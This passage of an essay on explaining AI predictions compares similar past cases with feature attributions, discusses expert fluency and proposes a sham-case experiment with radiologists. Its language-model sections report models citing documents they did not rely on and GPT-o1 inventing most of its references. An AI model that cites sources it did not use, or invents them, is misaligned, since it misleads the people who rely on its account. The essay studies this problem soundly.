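| Condition from grade 3 to grade 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second house sold for $710,000, which the program adjusts to $662,300. It then averages the two results, giving slightly more weight to the more similar house, and arrives at $620,200.

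Each adjustment is a kind of feature attribution. SHAP divides up the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction, while this method divides up the difference between the new house and one that somebody bought. The method also works for the hospital example. Case B, a patient the hospital sent home, had a score of 0.7. The new patient's fever is one unit higher, which adds 0.6 and gives a score of 1.3. A doctor would see both the earlier case and the higher fever that may make it a poor precedent.

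The adjustments also give an expert something to check. An appraiser might well ask why moving a house a twentieth of a mile closer to downtown should add $44,800, a question that a list of two similar houses would not have prompted.

The effect of a feature often isn't constant, so the program breaks the path from one house to the other into short steps, called a trace, and fits a straight line to the model's predictions within each step. It favours traces that change few features at a time, change each feature only once, never reverse direction and have steps of similar size. These preferences make the trace easier to follow but less faithful to the model. In the example, the model's estimates are $554,400 for the first house and $504,600 for the new one, a difference of about $50,000, but the adjustments add up to only about $29,000.

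On average, though, traces did better than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues compared them with unadjusted cases, a linear regression fitted to the cases, and adjustments that assumed a constant effect for each feature. In tests on house prices, estimates based on traces were closest both to the model's predictions and to the true prices. Results for salaries and energy use were similar.

They then asked 330 people recruited online to estimate house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of the four kinds of explanation, with one to four past cases, and gave a range they were 90 per cent confident contained the true value. People who saw traces made significantly smaller errors than those who saw the other three kinds, and gave narrower ranges. The other three did not differ significantly from one another. A second case improved accuracy, but errors increased when people had four cases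 instead of three.

The experiment provides limited evidence about the claim because everyone saw past cases, so it did not compare cases with feature attributions alone. Participants also estimated true values, not the model's output. Since the traces start from real sale prices, people may have done better because they saw a better estimate, whether or not they understood the model.

Showing people an adjustment for each difference did not significantly reduce errors compared with showing unadjusted cases when the adjustments assumed constant effects. In an earlier study with 25 students, those who saw unadjusted cases sometimes relied on only the nearest one or two. Some students who saw traces liked following each step, but others found the detail overwhelming.

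Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. They liked the approach because it resembled their own work, and one said it would help them check a valuation quickly. But another warned that the houses in the middle of a trace don't exist and have no market price. The professionals also thought it unrealistic to expect every adjustment to move the price in the same direction. The study did not measure whether the approach made their valuations more accurate.

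This probably matches expert practice more closely than any other explanation here, and it does so by combining the two kinds. It also adapts old cases, which early case-based reasoning programs aimed to do and most retrieval systems do not.

### Do feature attributions do any better?

Feature attributions can also fail to reflect the model. Hanawa and colleagues took their test with random weights from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced it to examine heatmaps. Grad-CAM passed the test, but some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced much the same heatmap after the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. Such a heatmap may just trace the edges of objects in the picture.

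Yona and Greenfeld replied in 2021 that the tasks may have caused some of these failures. If the object in a picture is the only thing worth highlighting, a method could produce similar heatmaps for two networks without being at fault. For both heatmaps and similar cases, passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way. The explanation could still describe the model incorrectly.

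Attribution methods can disagree even when each calculates its scores correctly. Consider again the version of the hospital's model in which fever and age interact, with a score of 0.6 × fever + 0.1 × age + 0.2 × fever × age. For the patient with fever 2 and age 1, three reasonable methods give different answers:

| Method | Fever | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Fall in the score if the feature were average | 1.6 | 0.5 |
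| Change in the score per small unit of the feature | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Age looks minor in the first row and more than half as important as fever in the last. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) called this the disagreement problem and found that data scientists often resolve it with rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method. A doctor who sees only one chart won't know that another method would have given the features different weights.

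Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). It applies to methods, including SHAP, that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and the explanation of a sum of two models must equal the sum of their separate explanations. If the model can be moderately complex, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how its output would respond to a change in a feature.

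For example, suppose two models use only fever, and both have an average prediction of zero. For a patient with a fever value of 2, both give a score of 1.2, so the Shapley value of fever is 1.2 in each. But if the fever value rises to 3, one model's score goes up and the other's goes down. The attribution divides the score correctly, but a doctor who uses it to predict how the score will change if the patient gets worse could be wrong.

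Attributions can still be useful despite the theorems, because the scores for a plain sum, like the hospital's original model, are exact. As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding what one wants to know and running the model on inputs that test it. To learn what the model predicts at a fever of 3, the doctor can enter that value.

Whether an explanation is faithful therefore depends on how it is produced, not just on whether it uses cases or features. A nearest-neighbour vote and the terms of a linear formula are both faithful, but cases found by comparing raw inputs are poor evidence about the model, as are heatmaps that stay much the same when its weights are randomised. For the large networks that hospitals use to read images, the usual versions of both kinds of explanation are approximations. These can be very bad, as with the heatmaps of muscle scans that contained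 almost no information about the model.

### Language models that cite cases

A language model can write an answer and cite a court judgment or a medical case report in support. In many systems, a search program first retrieves documents and adds them to the model's input, so the cited case may have contributed to the answer. But the model may instead have produced the answer from what it learned in training and then cited a document that fits.

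*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model relied on the document. The paper uses *post-rationalisation* to mean finding a source for an answer the model already had. In one experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful, though this figure may not hold for newer models.

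Deleting the cited document and asking again may not show whether the model used it. If two retrieved judgments contain the same rule, the answer may stay the same when only one is deleted, even though the model used both. *ContextCite*, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this by removing many random combinations of passages, recording how likely the model is to give its original answer each time, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. LIME does much the same with the words of a text, but *ContextCite* uses the sources as features, so each past case gets a score for its contribution to the answer.

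A lawyer can still check whether a cited judgment exists and supports the argument, however the model came to cite it. That may be all she needs to write a brief. She needs more if she wants to know why the model favoured one side, or whether it would change its answer if a higher court overruled the judgment. A human judge's citations may not show these things any better, as the war-crimes experiments suggested.

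## Can an explanation seem expert-like because it is easy to follow?

A pathologist who looks at three slides retrieved from similar past cases and says "this is how I think" may have noticed a real resemblance to her own reasoning, or she may just have found the slides easy to take in. People can mistake this ease, which psychologists call *fluency*, for truth or understanding. If experts make this mistake with explanations, their approval is weak evidence that similar cases match their reasoning.

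The argument has three premises:

1. People judge an explanation partly by how easy it is to process.
2. Experts find familiar forms easy to process, such as a past case with its outcome or a short narrative like those in patients' notes.
3. An explanation can become easier to process without becoming more faithful to the model.

It follows that more experts may agree with "this is how I think" even though they learn no more about the model from the explanation. This would weaken experts' ratings as evidence that similar cases match expert reasoning, but it wouldn't show that they fail to match it. The third premise is hard to dispute, since a program can find reasonable-looking cases without using the model at all, but the other two need evidence.

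### Ease and the feeling of understanding

The psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed research on fluency in 2009. Across many experiments, people tended to think a statement more likely to be true when it was easy to process, even if the ease came from something irrelevant, such as a clearer typeface.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related mistake in 2002, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain them. A doctor who approves of an explanation without having to use it may likewise overestimate how well they understand it.

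The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in the same year that the feeling of understanding is a poor sign that a scientific explanation is correct, because overconfidence and hindsight can also produce it. None of these three works is about experts reading explanations of AI predictions.

Experiments with *placebo explanations* come closer to testing this. A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information, for example "we recommend this meal because our program selected it for you". Social psychologists had already found that people comply with a request more often when it comes with a justification, even an empty one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether placebos also affect trust, using 30 people and a prototype that gave nutrition advice. One group saw no explanations, one saw placebos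 and one saw real explanations. Trust was similar with placebos and real explanations, but with about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

People don't accept every explanation, however. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier with explanations of its individual predictions. When the explanations made little sense to a human, people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they could see how often it was right.

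Perhaps people accept an explanation unless something in it looks wrong. They can object to a highlight on the wrong part of a picture, but an empty sentence contains nothing to object to. If so, both results are a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because people would reject a faithful explanation of a strange model but accept an empty one.

### Lay people's preference for examples

The largest study of preferences compared similar cases with five other methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, showed 455 people recruited online a prediction with two explanations at a time and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 choices. The table shows how often people chose the similar cases when these were one of the two options, and the same figure for the most popular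 other method:

| Material | Similar cases | Most popular other method |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 89.6% | 50.8% (Grad-CAM++) |
| Heart tracings | 84.8% | 42.0% (Grad-CAM++) |
| Spoken words | 70.9% | 48.1% (Grad-CAM++) |
| Short messages | 43.7% | 70.4% (LIME) |

Jeyakumar and colleagues doubted that the average participant could interpret a heart tracing, so they supplied the correct label in the questions they used to screen out careless answers. People still strongly preferred the similar cases. Anyone can see that two wavy lines look alike without knowing what either means for the heart. This preference can hardly come from a match with how participants diagnose heart problems, because most of them presumably could not diagnose them.

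Similar cases lost their appeal with text, where the nearest messages often seemed unrelated to the one in question. People apparently liked similar cases when they could see the similarity at a glance, as the fluency argument predicts.

The methods that highlight parts of the input sometimes marked the sky in a photograph of an aeroplane or a flat stretch of a heart tracing, and people dislike explanations that point to features they would ignore. Such a highlight can still reveal a fault in the model, as the flower did with the bee classifier. Jeyakumar and colleagues measured only preference, so we can't tell from their results which explanations helped people understand the model or notice its errors.

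### When people like one explanation and do better with another

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measured both liking and performance. The researchers showed lay people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and was right 75 per cent of the time. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Like a feature attribution, the list names parts of the input, but it doesn't give them scores.

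In one experiment, people had to predict the AI's answer. In the other, different people had to judge the meal themselves with the AI's advice:

| | Predicting the AI's answer (183 people) | Judging the meal (65 people who saw explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI most people preferred | the one with examples (62%) | the one with ingredients (63%) |
| Which AI most people trusted more | the one with examples (58%) | the one with ingredients (65%) |
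| Accuracy when the AI made an error, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI made an error, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

When people predicted the AI's answer, they found the examples less mentally demanding and preferred them, but they were right 64 per cent of the time with either type of explanation. This fits the fluency argument that people prefer an easier explanation even when it doesn't improve their performance.

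When people judged the meals themselves, they preferred the ingredients but did better with the examples if the AI was wrong. Average accuracy hid this difference. With correct advice, people were right 78 per cent of the time with examples and 81 per cent with ingredients, a gap that was not significant. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, the overall results were almost the same:

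examples: 0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63 = 74 per cent

ingredients: 0.75 × 81 + 0.25 × 48 = 73 per cent

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people judging meals followed the AI rather than make the effort to check the ingredients. They also suggest that people may have thought this AI more competent because its explanations seemed to require more thought. If so, people don't always favour the easier explanation. However, the researchers asked how demanding the explanations were only in the prediction experiment, and people judging meals may have found a list of ingredients easy to glance at, even if it was hard to check.

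The reversal matters for studies with experts. People preferred examples when the task made them study the explanations, and again when 11 people, mostly graduate students, judged the meals while thinking aloud. A doctor who rates explanations in a research session also studies them closely, but her preference may be different in a busy clinic, where her attention is on the patient.

### Feeling informed without predicting better

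People can also be wrong about how much an explanation has taught them. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked healthy volunteers to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and to choose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual, with advice from a fictitious system. One group saw the system's rule, for example that it advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Another group saw two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had proved correct. A third group saw no explanation.

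In the first experiment, with 45 people, those who had seen rules were better at identifying which factor had decided the advice. They also felt they understood the system better than people without explanations did. But neither rules nor examples made people significantly better at predicting the system's advice in new situations. How well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (−0.007).

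In the second experiment, another 45 people used a system that was right two thirds of the time. Both kinds of explanation made them follow its advice more often, but neither significantly improved their decisions. Examples seemed slightly more persuasive than rules, but the difference was not significant, with only about 15 people in each group. Some participants said that the examples inspired trust.

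Each person in the examples group saw a past situation with the opposite advice. A hot day that called for a normal dose supports the advice to take less on a cold day, because it suggests that temperature makes the difference, so this example needn't have made people more cautious. A counterexample in HYPO's sense would have been another cold day on which the lower dose was wrong.

### What makes a case convincing?

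Counterexamples can make explanations less popular. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023) asked 89 people to rate explanations from a system that predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal limit for driving. Most were young and had a background in science or engineering, but they were not experts in the subject. The system showed the most similar past drinker alone, with a summary of the similarities, or with a counterexample, which was the most similar drinker who had the opposite result.

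People rated the explanations with a counterexample lowest. Adding a counterexample to the nearest case reduced convincingness by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and reduced trust by a similar amount. About half the predictions were wrong, so doubt was often justified, and the more convincing explanations left out the case most likely to raise it.

Gates and colleagues expected counterexamples to do better, and they suggest that experts in a harder subject might make more use of them. They also describe an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, in which counterexamples had little effect overall but helped when people thought the recommendation was wrong. The pathologists who wanted similar images with other diagnoses as a safety net would presumably agree that counterexamples are useful in that situation.

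Some people also answered a series of questions that led the system to the similar case, so they could see part of its search. This made no significant difference to their ratings. Apparently, people can find a case equally convincing whether or not they know why the system chose it.

People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was depended on whether the prediction was correct and how closely the past case matched, even though nobody told them which predictions were wrong. Gates and colleagues think that errors and poor matches lowered the ratings, but they did not establish this.

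### What clinicians say they prefer

Only two of the preference and satisfaction studies here used experts. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, of whom 25 were nurses and three were doctors. A model read the notes from a patient's admission to intensive care and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. The clinicians saw four kinds of explanation:

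- words highlighted by LIME
- words highlighted according to the model's attention weights, which are numbers it uses internally to relate words to one another
- the three most similar past patients with the predicted outcome
- a written rationale by the language model GPT-4

Fifteen clinicians liked the written rationales best and 12 preferred LIME. Explanations by similar patients came last when clinicians considered which method they would use in practice. Yet many more clinicians said that similar patients and written rationales increased trust than said the same of either kind of highlighting.

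GPT-4 had not made the predictions. It received the patient's notes and wrote reasons for and against the predicted outcome, so its rationales could sound sensible whatever the other model had relied on. Hou and Wang counted a comment as calling an explanation "accurate" if the clinician said it fitted their expectations or way of thinking. Fifteen clinicians made such comments about the rationales, and 14 made them about LIME's highlights. LIME at least tests how the model responds to missing words, while GPT-4's rationales were written without any check on the model. Clinicians' sense that an explanation matched their thinking therefore did little to show whether it was based on how the model behaved.

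Hou and Wang conclude that clinicians strongly prefer explanations that replicate clinical reasoning, such as similar patients and written rationales. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with similar patients ranking last. The low ranking may partly reflect poor retrieval, since 14 clinicians wanted better similar-patient explanations and some asked for closer matches. The survey did not measure how the clinicians reasoned or whether any explanation improved their decisions.

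*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), a small study in *PLOS Digital Health*, examined how well physicians' satisfaction tracks the quality of the answers they read. Five hospital physicians asked GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians, about their own difficult cases. They later rated answers to new questions without knowing whether one of these systems or a human researcher had written them. The median rating for the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages.

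Other researchers then checked the citations and found that about 65 per cent of GPT-o1's referred to sources that did not exist, while none of OpenEvidence's did. Physicians were not noticeably more satisfied with OpenEvidence, and across all three systems, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with citation quality.

Advice can look the same whether its references are real or invented, so these results fit the fluency argument. But Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not measure whether the advice was medically correct, and answers with invented references may still have been right, so they can't tell whether the physicians were satisfied with bad advice. The physicians also rated the human answers, whose citations were all real, as slightly clearer and more reliable. Those differences would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing several questions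 at once, but the physicians may still have noticed something.

The answers in this study were advice from language models, not explanations of another model's predictions. The rate of invented citations may be out of date, because newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-o1. The more lasting result is that physicians were about equally satisfied whether most references were real or invented.

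### Are similar cases easy to follow?

One reply to the fluency argument is that comparing cases takes effort. The doctors who diagnosed pigmented skin lesions spent more than three times as long on similar images as on a list of probabilities. In van der Waa and colleagues' study, only people in the examples group complained that the information was not concise and well arranged. Hou and Wang's clinicians disagreed widely about how understandable the similar-patient explanations were, but none rated the written rationales negatively.

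How easy similar cases are to follow seems to depend heavily on what the reader has to compare. People found four photographs of food, which take a moment to compare, less demanding than a list of ingredients. Three sets of intensive-care notes take much longer. Similar cases may therefore be easier to follow than feature attribution for a dermatologist comparing photographs, but harder for an intensive-care nurse comparing notes.

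If prose is usually easier to follow than cases, the fluency argument counts more against written rationales than against similar cases. The lay people who diagnosed moles fit this pattern, since they followed the AI most readily, right or wrong, when it came with a written explanation. If clinicians find similar patients' notes hard to read, ease alone is also a weaker explanation for their trust in those cases. This evidence is indirect, however, because none of these studies timed experts on both similar cases and written explanations of the same predictions.

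### Can experts check the cases?

A second reply is that a similar case is evidence even when it is easy to read. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' examples, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compared the plate with the four photographs of similar meals could see the mistake, whereas a placebo explanation would give them nothing to check the AI's answer against.

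Lay people caught more of the AI's errors with examples in that experiment. Van der Waa and colleagues found no significant benefit, perhaps because two past situations described in words don't reveal an error as clearly as a photograph of the wrong food. The evidence for experts is even weaker. The physicians who diagnosed skin conditions did slightly better on the AI's errors when they saw similar cases, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

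People may not check something even when they can. A physician can look up a reference in a minute, but satisfaction was no lower when most of the references were invented. Ben Shitrit and colleagues do not report how many references the physicians looked up.

### When ease is a useful signal

The third reply is that ease may be a good guide for someone who knows the subject. A cardiologist can probably read a correct account of a heart attack quickly because each detail fits what she knows. A wrong detail would make her stop, while a lay reader would find the account equally easy to read with or without the error.

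Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 80 are right. The cardiologist finds the explanation easy to follow for 72 of the right predictions and 8 of the wrong ones. A language model then rewrites all the explanations in fluent clinical prose, and she now finds 95 per cent of them easy, whether the prediction is right or wrong:

| Explanations | Easy to follow, prediction right | Easy to follow, prediction wrong | Chance the prediction is right if the explanation is easy | Chance it is right if the explanation is hard |
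|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 8 | 90% | 40% |
| Rewritten | 76 | 19 | 80% | 80% |

With the original explanations, difficulty following one was a useful warning that the prediction might be wrong. After the rewriting, she can no longer use ease to judge a prediction, because an explanation is as likely to be easy to follow when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. She may still feel more confident, since she now finds 95 explanations easy to follow instead of 80.

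None of the studies here tested whether ease is a valid signal for experts. Gates and colleagues' participants responded to whether predictions were correct without being told, which is encouraging, but most people know roughly how drinking affects the body, and the study included no experts for comparison. The example also shows that an expert's knowledge isn't enough. Ease is informative only if wrong predictions tend to come with explanations that are harder to follow, and a system that shows only past cases with the predicted diagnosis weakens that link.

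## What experiment would settle the question?

An experiment could give some experts *sham cases*, which look just as similar as the true ones and have the same labels but played no part in the model's prediction. This would test whether experts approve of similar cases for what they reveal about the model or only for how they look. If experts approve of sham cases as readily as true ones, we can learn little about the model from their approval.

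No trial with experts seems to have made this comparison, so the design below is a proposal, though it combines published methods. Its main measure is simulatability, or how well a doctor can predict what the model will do, because a sham case shouldn't improve those predictions even if it helps her diagnose the patient.

### Can people predict the model?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two tests of simulatability. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, people saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted its output on an edited version of that input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

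Participants did not see an explanation of the input they had to predict, because a LIME chart almost reveals the model's output. In the forward test, the model was wrong on half the inputs, so a participant who always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent.

The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. They predicted whether a model would call a film review positive, or whether it would classify someone as earning more than $50,000 a year. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they got explanations. The first two columns of results divide the answers by test, and the last two divide the same answers by material:

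| Explanation | Forward test | Edited inputs | Income tables | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 | **+11.3** | +1.0 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly fixes the prediction) | +0.9 | +5.7 | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Nearest prototype | −2.6 | **+9.5** | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| Steps to an input with the opposite prediction | −0.9 | +2.5 | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 | +0.3 | +3.8 |

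Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant. In a table of 20 estimates, we would expect about one to reach significance by chance, and each combination of method and material had only about four tests. People also saw every question twice, which may have helped them a little even without explanations.

The results still come closest to a direct comparison of a case with feature scores on this measure. The attribution method did best on tables, and the prototype did best on edited inputs, perhaps because people could look at the prototype while they answered. But the prototypes came from a separate network that classifies by the nearest prototype, so the comparison changed the model as well as the explanation. The prototype display also included feature scores.

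People's ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. For the income tables, they gave prototypes the lowest average rating (4.2 out of 7) and LIME the highest (5.4). Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better on edited inputs when they rated the explanation highly, but couldn't rule out a modest link.

The collapsed-lung study by Folke and colleagues seems to be the only similar test with medical readers. Seven radiology residents and a medical student tried to predict the AI's eight diagnoses, four of which were wrong, and they predicted six correctly on average. Nobody made predictions without explanations, so we can't tell from this score how much the explanations helped.

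More recent work has mostly tested explanations written by language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that a model's written reasons helped people predict its answers to edited questions. They also tested language models as judges, and how much the explanations helped these judges depended on the kind of edit. When an edit added background facts, the stronger judge was already right 63 per cent of the time without an explanation, which left less room to improve. An experiment with doctors would therefore need a pilot study to find edits whose effect on the model the doctors can't already guess.

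### Sham explanations in earlier studies

Researchers have already tested sham heatmaps on lay people. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess someone's age from a photograph, most of them with help from a model. Some saw the model's true heatmap. Others saw a heatmap from a different model that had learned to use the background, or a random one that highlighted the edges of the picture. The predictions always came from the same good model, so only the explanation varied.

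| Display | Average error in years | Rating of the explanation (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 8.4 | – |
| True heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Heatmap from the other model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

In Chu and colleagues' study, the heatmaps had no significant effect on accuracy or on how closely people followed the model. Participants rated even the random heatmaps fairly well, although these highlighted walls instead of faces. Participants were not asked to predict the model's output on other photographs, so they may have learned something from the true heatmaps that the study didn't measure.

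In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) came closest to a sham control for cases. They asked lay people to predict which of two labels an image classifier would choose. Some saw examples that a program had selected to teach them the classifier's answer, and others saw randomly selected examples of the same two categories. They also varied whether people saw heatmaps.

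Without explanations, people largely assumed that the AI would give the same answer they would. They predicted its answer 85 per cent of the time when it was right but only 33 per cent when it was wrong. With the selected examples and heatmaps together, these figures were 79 and 44 per cent. Showing examples made no significant difference on average. When the AI was right, the selected examples led to better predictions than random ones. Heatmaps improved predictions when the AI was wrong but made them somewhat worse when it was right.

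This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters. But the program chose them for how well they teach, without checking whether the classifier had used them. A good teaching example may not have influenced the prediction, so the study doesn't show whether faithful cases work better than unfaithful ones.

An experiment can also vary faithfulness and agreement with the expert separately. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) showed doctors and students made-up heatmaps that highlighted either sensible or irrelevant parts of an image, and gave each heatmap a very high or very low faithfulness score. Participants knew how to read that score. A test of whether experts can recognise a sham explanation for themselves would have to withhold the score.

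### How experts judge before they see the AI

Suppose the experts are radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. Each would first judge a set of X-rays alone, giving a probability of pneumonia, marking the features she used, and naming any past patient who came to mind. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) describes a similar procedure, in which people marked the features they had relied on so that researchers could compare them with those LIME identified.

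These reports would show which kind of explanation matches the radiologist's own in form and content. But her reports may leave out what influenced her, so the researchers would also change the cases. They could fade a shadow on some X-rays and leave it at full strength on matched ones. They could also show her one patient and then, later, another with the same age and occupation but a different diagnosis, as in the experiment with the banker's electrocardiogram.

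Suppose fading the shadow lowers a radiologist's average estimate of the chance of pneumonia from 80 to 45 per cent, while first seeing a similar patient with pneumonia raises it from 50 to 58. Her judgement would depend much more on the shadow than on the earlier case, whatever she said about her reasoning. The comparison depends on how strong each change is, so every radiologist would need to get the same changes.

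This stage lets the experiment test whether explanations match expert reasoning, as well as compare displays. If similar cases help because experts think in cases, the radiologists whose judgements shift most after a recent case should benefit most from them. If the benefit is unrelated to the size of that shift, similar cases may still be useful, but the usual explanation for why they work would look doubtful.

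### Five displays of the same prediction

The model should be one for which "true case" has a clear meaning. A nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a vote among seven stored X-rays would do. Each radiologist would see the same model's predictions with one of five displays:

| Display | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|
| None | the prediction alone |
| True cases | the seven X-rays that voted, with their diagnoses |
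| Sham cases | seven X-rays with the same diagnoses that had no vote |
| True heatmap | regions that change the vote when hidden |
| Sham heatmap | equally large and bright regions that hardly affect the vote |

The sham cases would have the same mix of diagnoses as the true cases, such as five with pneumonia and two without, so the labels alone couldn't give the true cases an advantage. Other radiologists would first confirm that both sets looked equally similar to the patient. If they couldn't find any convincing sham cases, that would suggest that the model and radiologists judge similarity in much the same way.

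The two sets should also be equally clear and typical. If the sham cases were worse examples of pneumonia, they could fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) found that non-experts were better at recognising the model's errors when they saw neighbours chosen for sharing important features than when they saw ordinary nearest neighbours.

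After each case, the radiologist would make her own diagnosis and rate how closely the explanation resembled the way she would reach one. Later, she would predict the model's answer on edited X-rays, half of which changed its answer. Diagnosis should come first because the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues suggested that predicting the model's answer makes people study explanations more closely.

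True cases could help a radiologist predict the model's answers on edited X-rays. If the model relies partly on a hospital's stamp in the corner, most of the true cases will probably have that stamp. If she notices this, she could predict that masking the stamp will change the answer. The sham cases would have the stamp no more often than other X-rays with the same diagnosis, so they would give her little reason to suspect that the model relies on it.

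The AI should be wrong on half the cases, and both trainees and specialists should take part. Researchers can get more errors by using a worse model, as *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) did in a test with three classifiers, but a worse model also produces different explanations. Chen and colleagues kept the same models in their think-aloud study and selected more of the cases the models got wrong, 6 out of 16. This selection makes the AI seem less reliable than it is, so participants may trust it less.

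### What each result would mean

The comparison between true and sham cases has four main outcomes:

| Rated as more expert-like | Better predictions on edited X-rays | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | the apparent match is only plausibility |
| neither | true cases | true cases carry information about the model, but experts' approval doesn't detect it |
| true cases | true cases | the match carries information, and experts can detect it |
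| true cases | neither | experts notice a difference that doesn't help them understand the model |

The researchers should conclude "neither" only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within a margin they decided in advance to treat as practically equal, such as 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small trial can miss a large difference.

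The radiologists' own diagnoses would also show whether true cases help them catch the AI's errors more than sham cases do. Suppose they correct 30 per cent of the errors with no explanation, 38 per cent with sham cases and 40 per cent with true ones. Most of the benefit would then come from having comparable X-rays to look at, whether or not the model used them. That would be a good reason to show doctors past cases as a reference, but not to present them as the model's reasons. If only true cases helped radiologists catch errors and predict the model's behaviour, the match with expert reasoning would be useful for checking an AI.

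To show that cases are better than feature attributions, true cases would also have to beat true heatmaps, and by more than sham cases beat sham heatmaps. Otherwise, the advantage might come from the format. The result could also differ between right and wrong predictions, which a single average would hide. Yang and colleagues found that heatmaps were better for wrong predictions and cases were better for right ones.

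### How many experts would it take?

Suppose experts predict the model correctly on 60 per cent of edited X-rays with sham cases and 70 per cent with true ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353 decisions

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The formula assumes that all the decisions are independent, but 12 answers from one radiologist are not, since a radiologist who is good at predicting the model will tend to do well on all of them. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike one person's answers are. If it is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of

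1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1

so each group needs about 741 decisions, or 62 radiologists. Giving each one more X-rays helps less and less:

| X-rays per radiologist | Decisions needed per group | Radiologists needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 530 | 89 |
| 12 | 741 | 62 |
| 24 | 1,165 | 49 |

Each group would need at least 36 radiologists, no matter how many X-rays the experiment used. The row for six also applies to catching errors if the AI is wrong on six of the 12 cases each radiologist diagnoses.

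The experiment would need 310 radiologists in five groups of 62, or 620 if it had to answer the question separately for trainees and specialists. The dermatology trial had about 19 physicians per group. Testing whether true cases outperform sham cases by more than true heatmaps outperform sham heatmaps would take roughly twice as many people per group, because the calculation combines the uncertainty of four groups. Detecting a smaller difference, between 60 and 64 per cent, would take about 404 radiologists per group.

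A smaller first trial could compare only true cases, sham cases and no explanation, and would need 186 radiologists. It could show whether experts' approval of cases depends on the model at all, but not whether cases are better than heatmaps.

The analysis should account for differences in difficulty between X-rays and in skill between radiologists. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a suitable model for an experiment in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The model gives each participant and each text a separate baseline. It also lets the effect of an explanation depend on the true answer, because some explanations in a pilot study seemed to push people towards answering "human". Seeing similar past cases might push radiologists towards "pneumonia", which would look like skill if most of the patients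 had it.

### Could fewer experts see every display?

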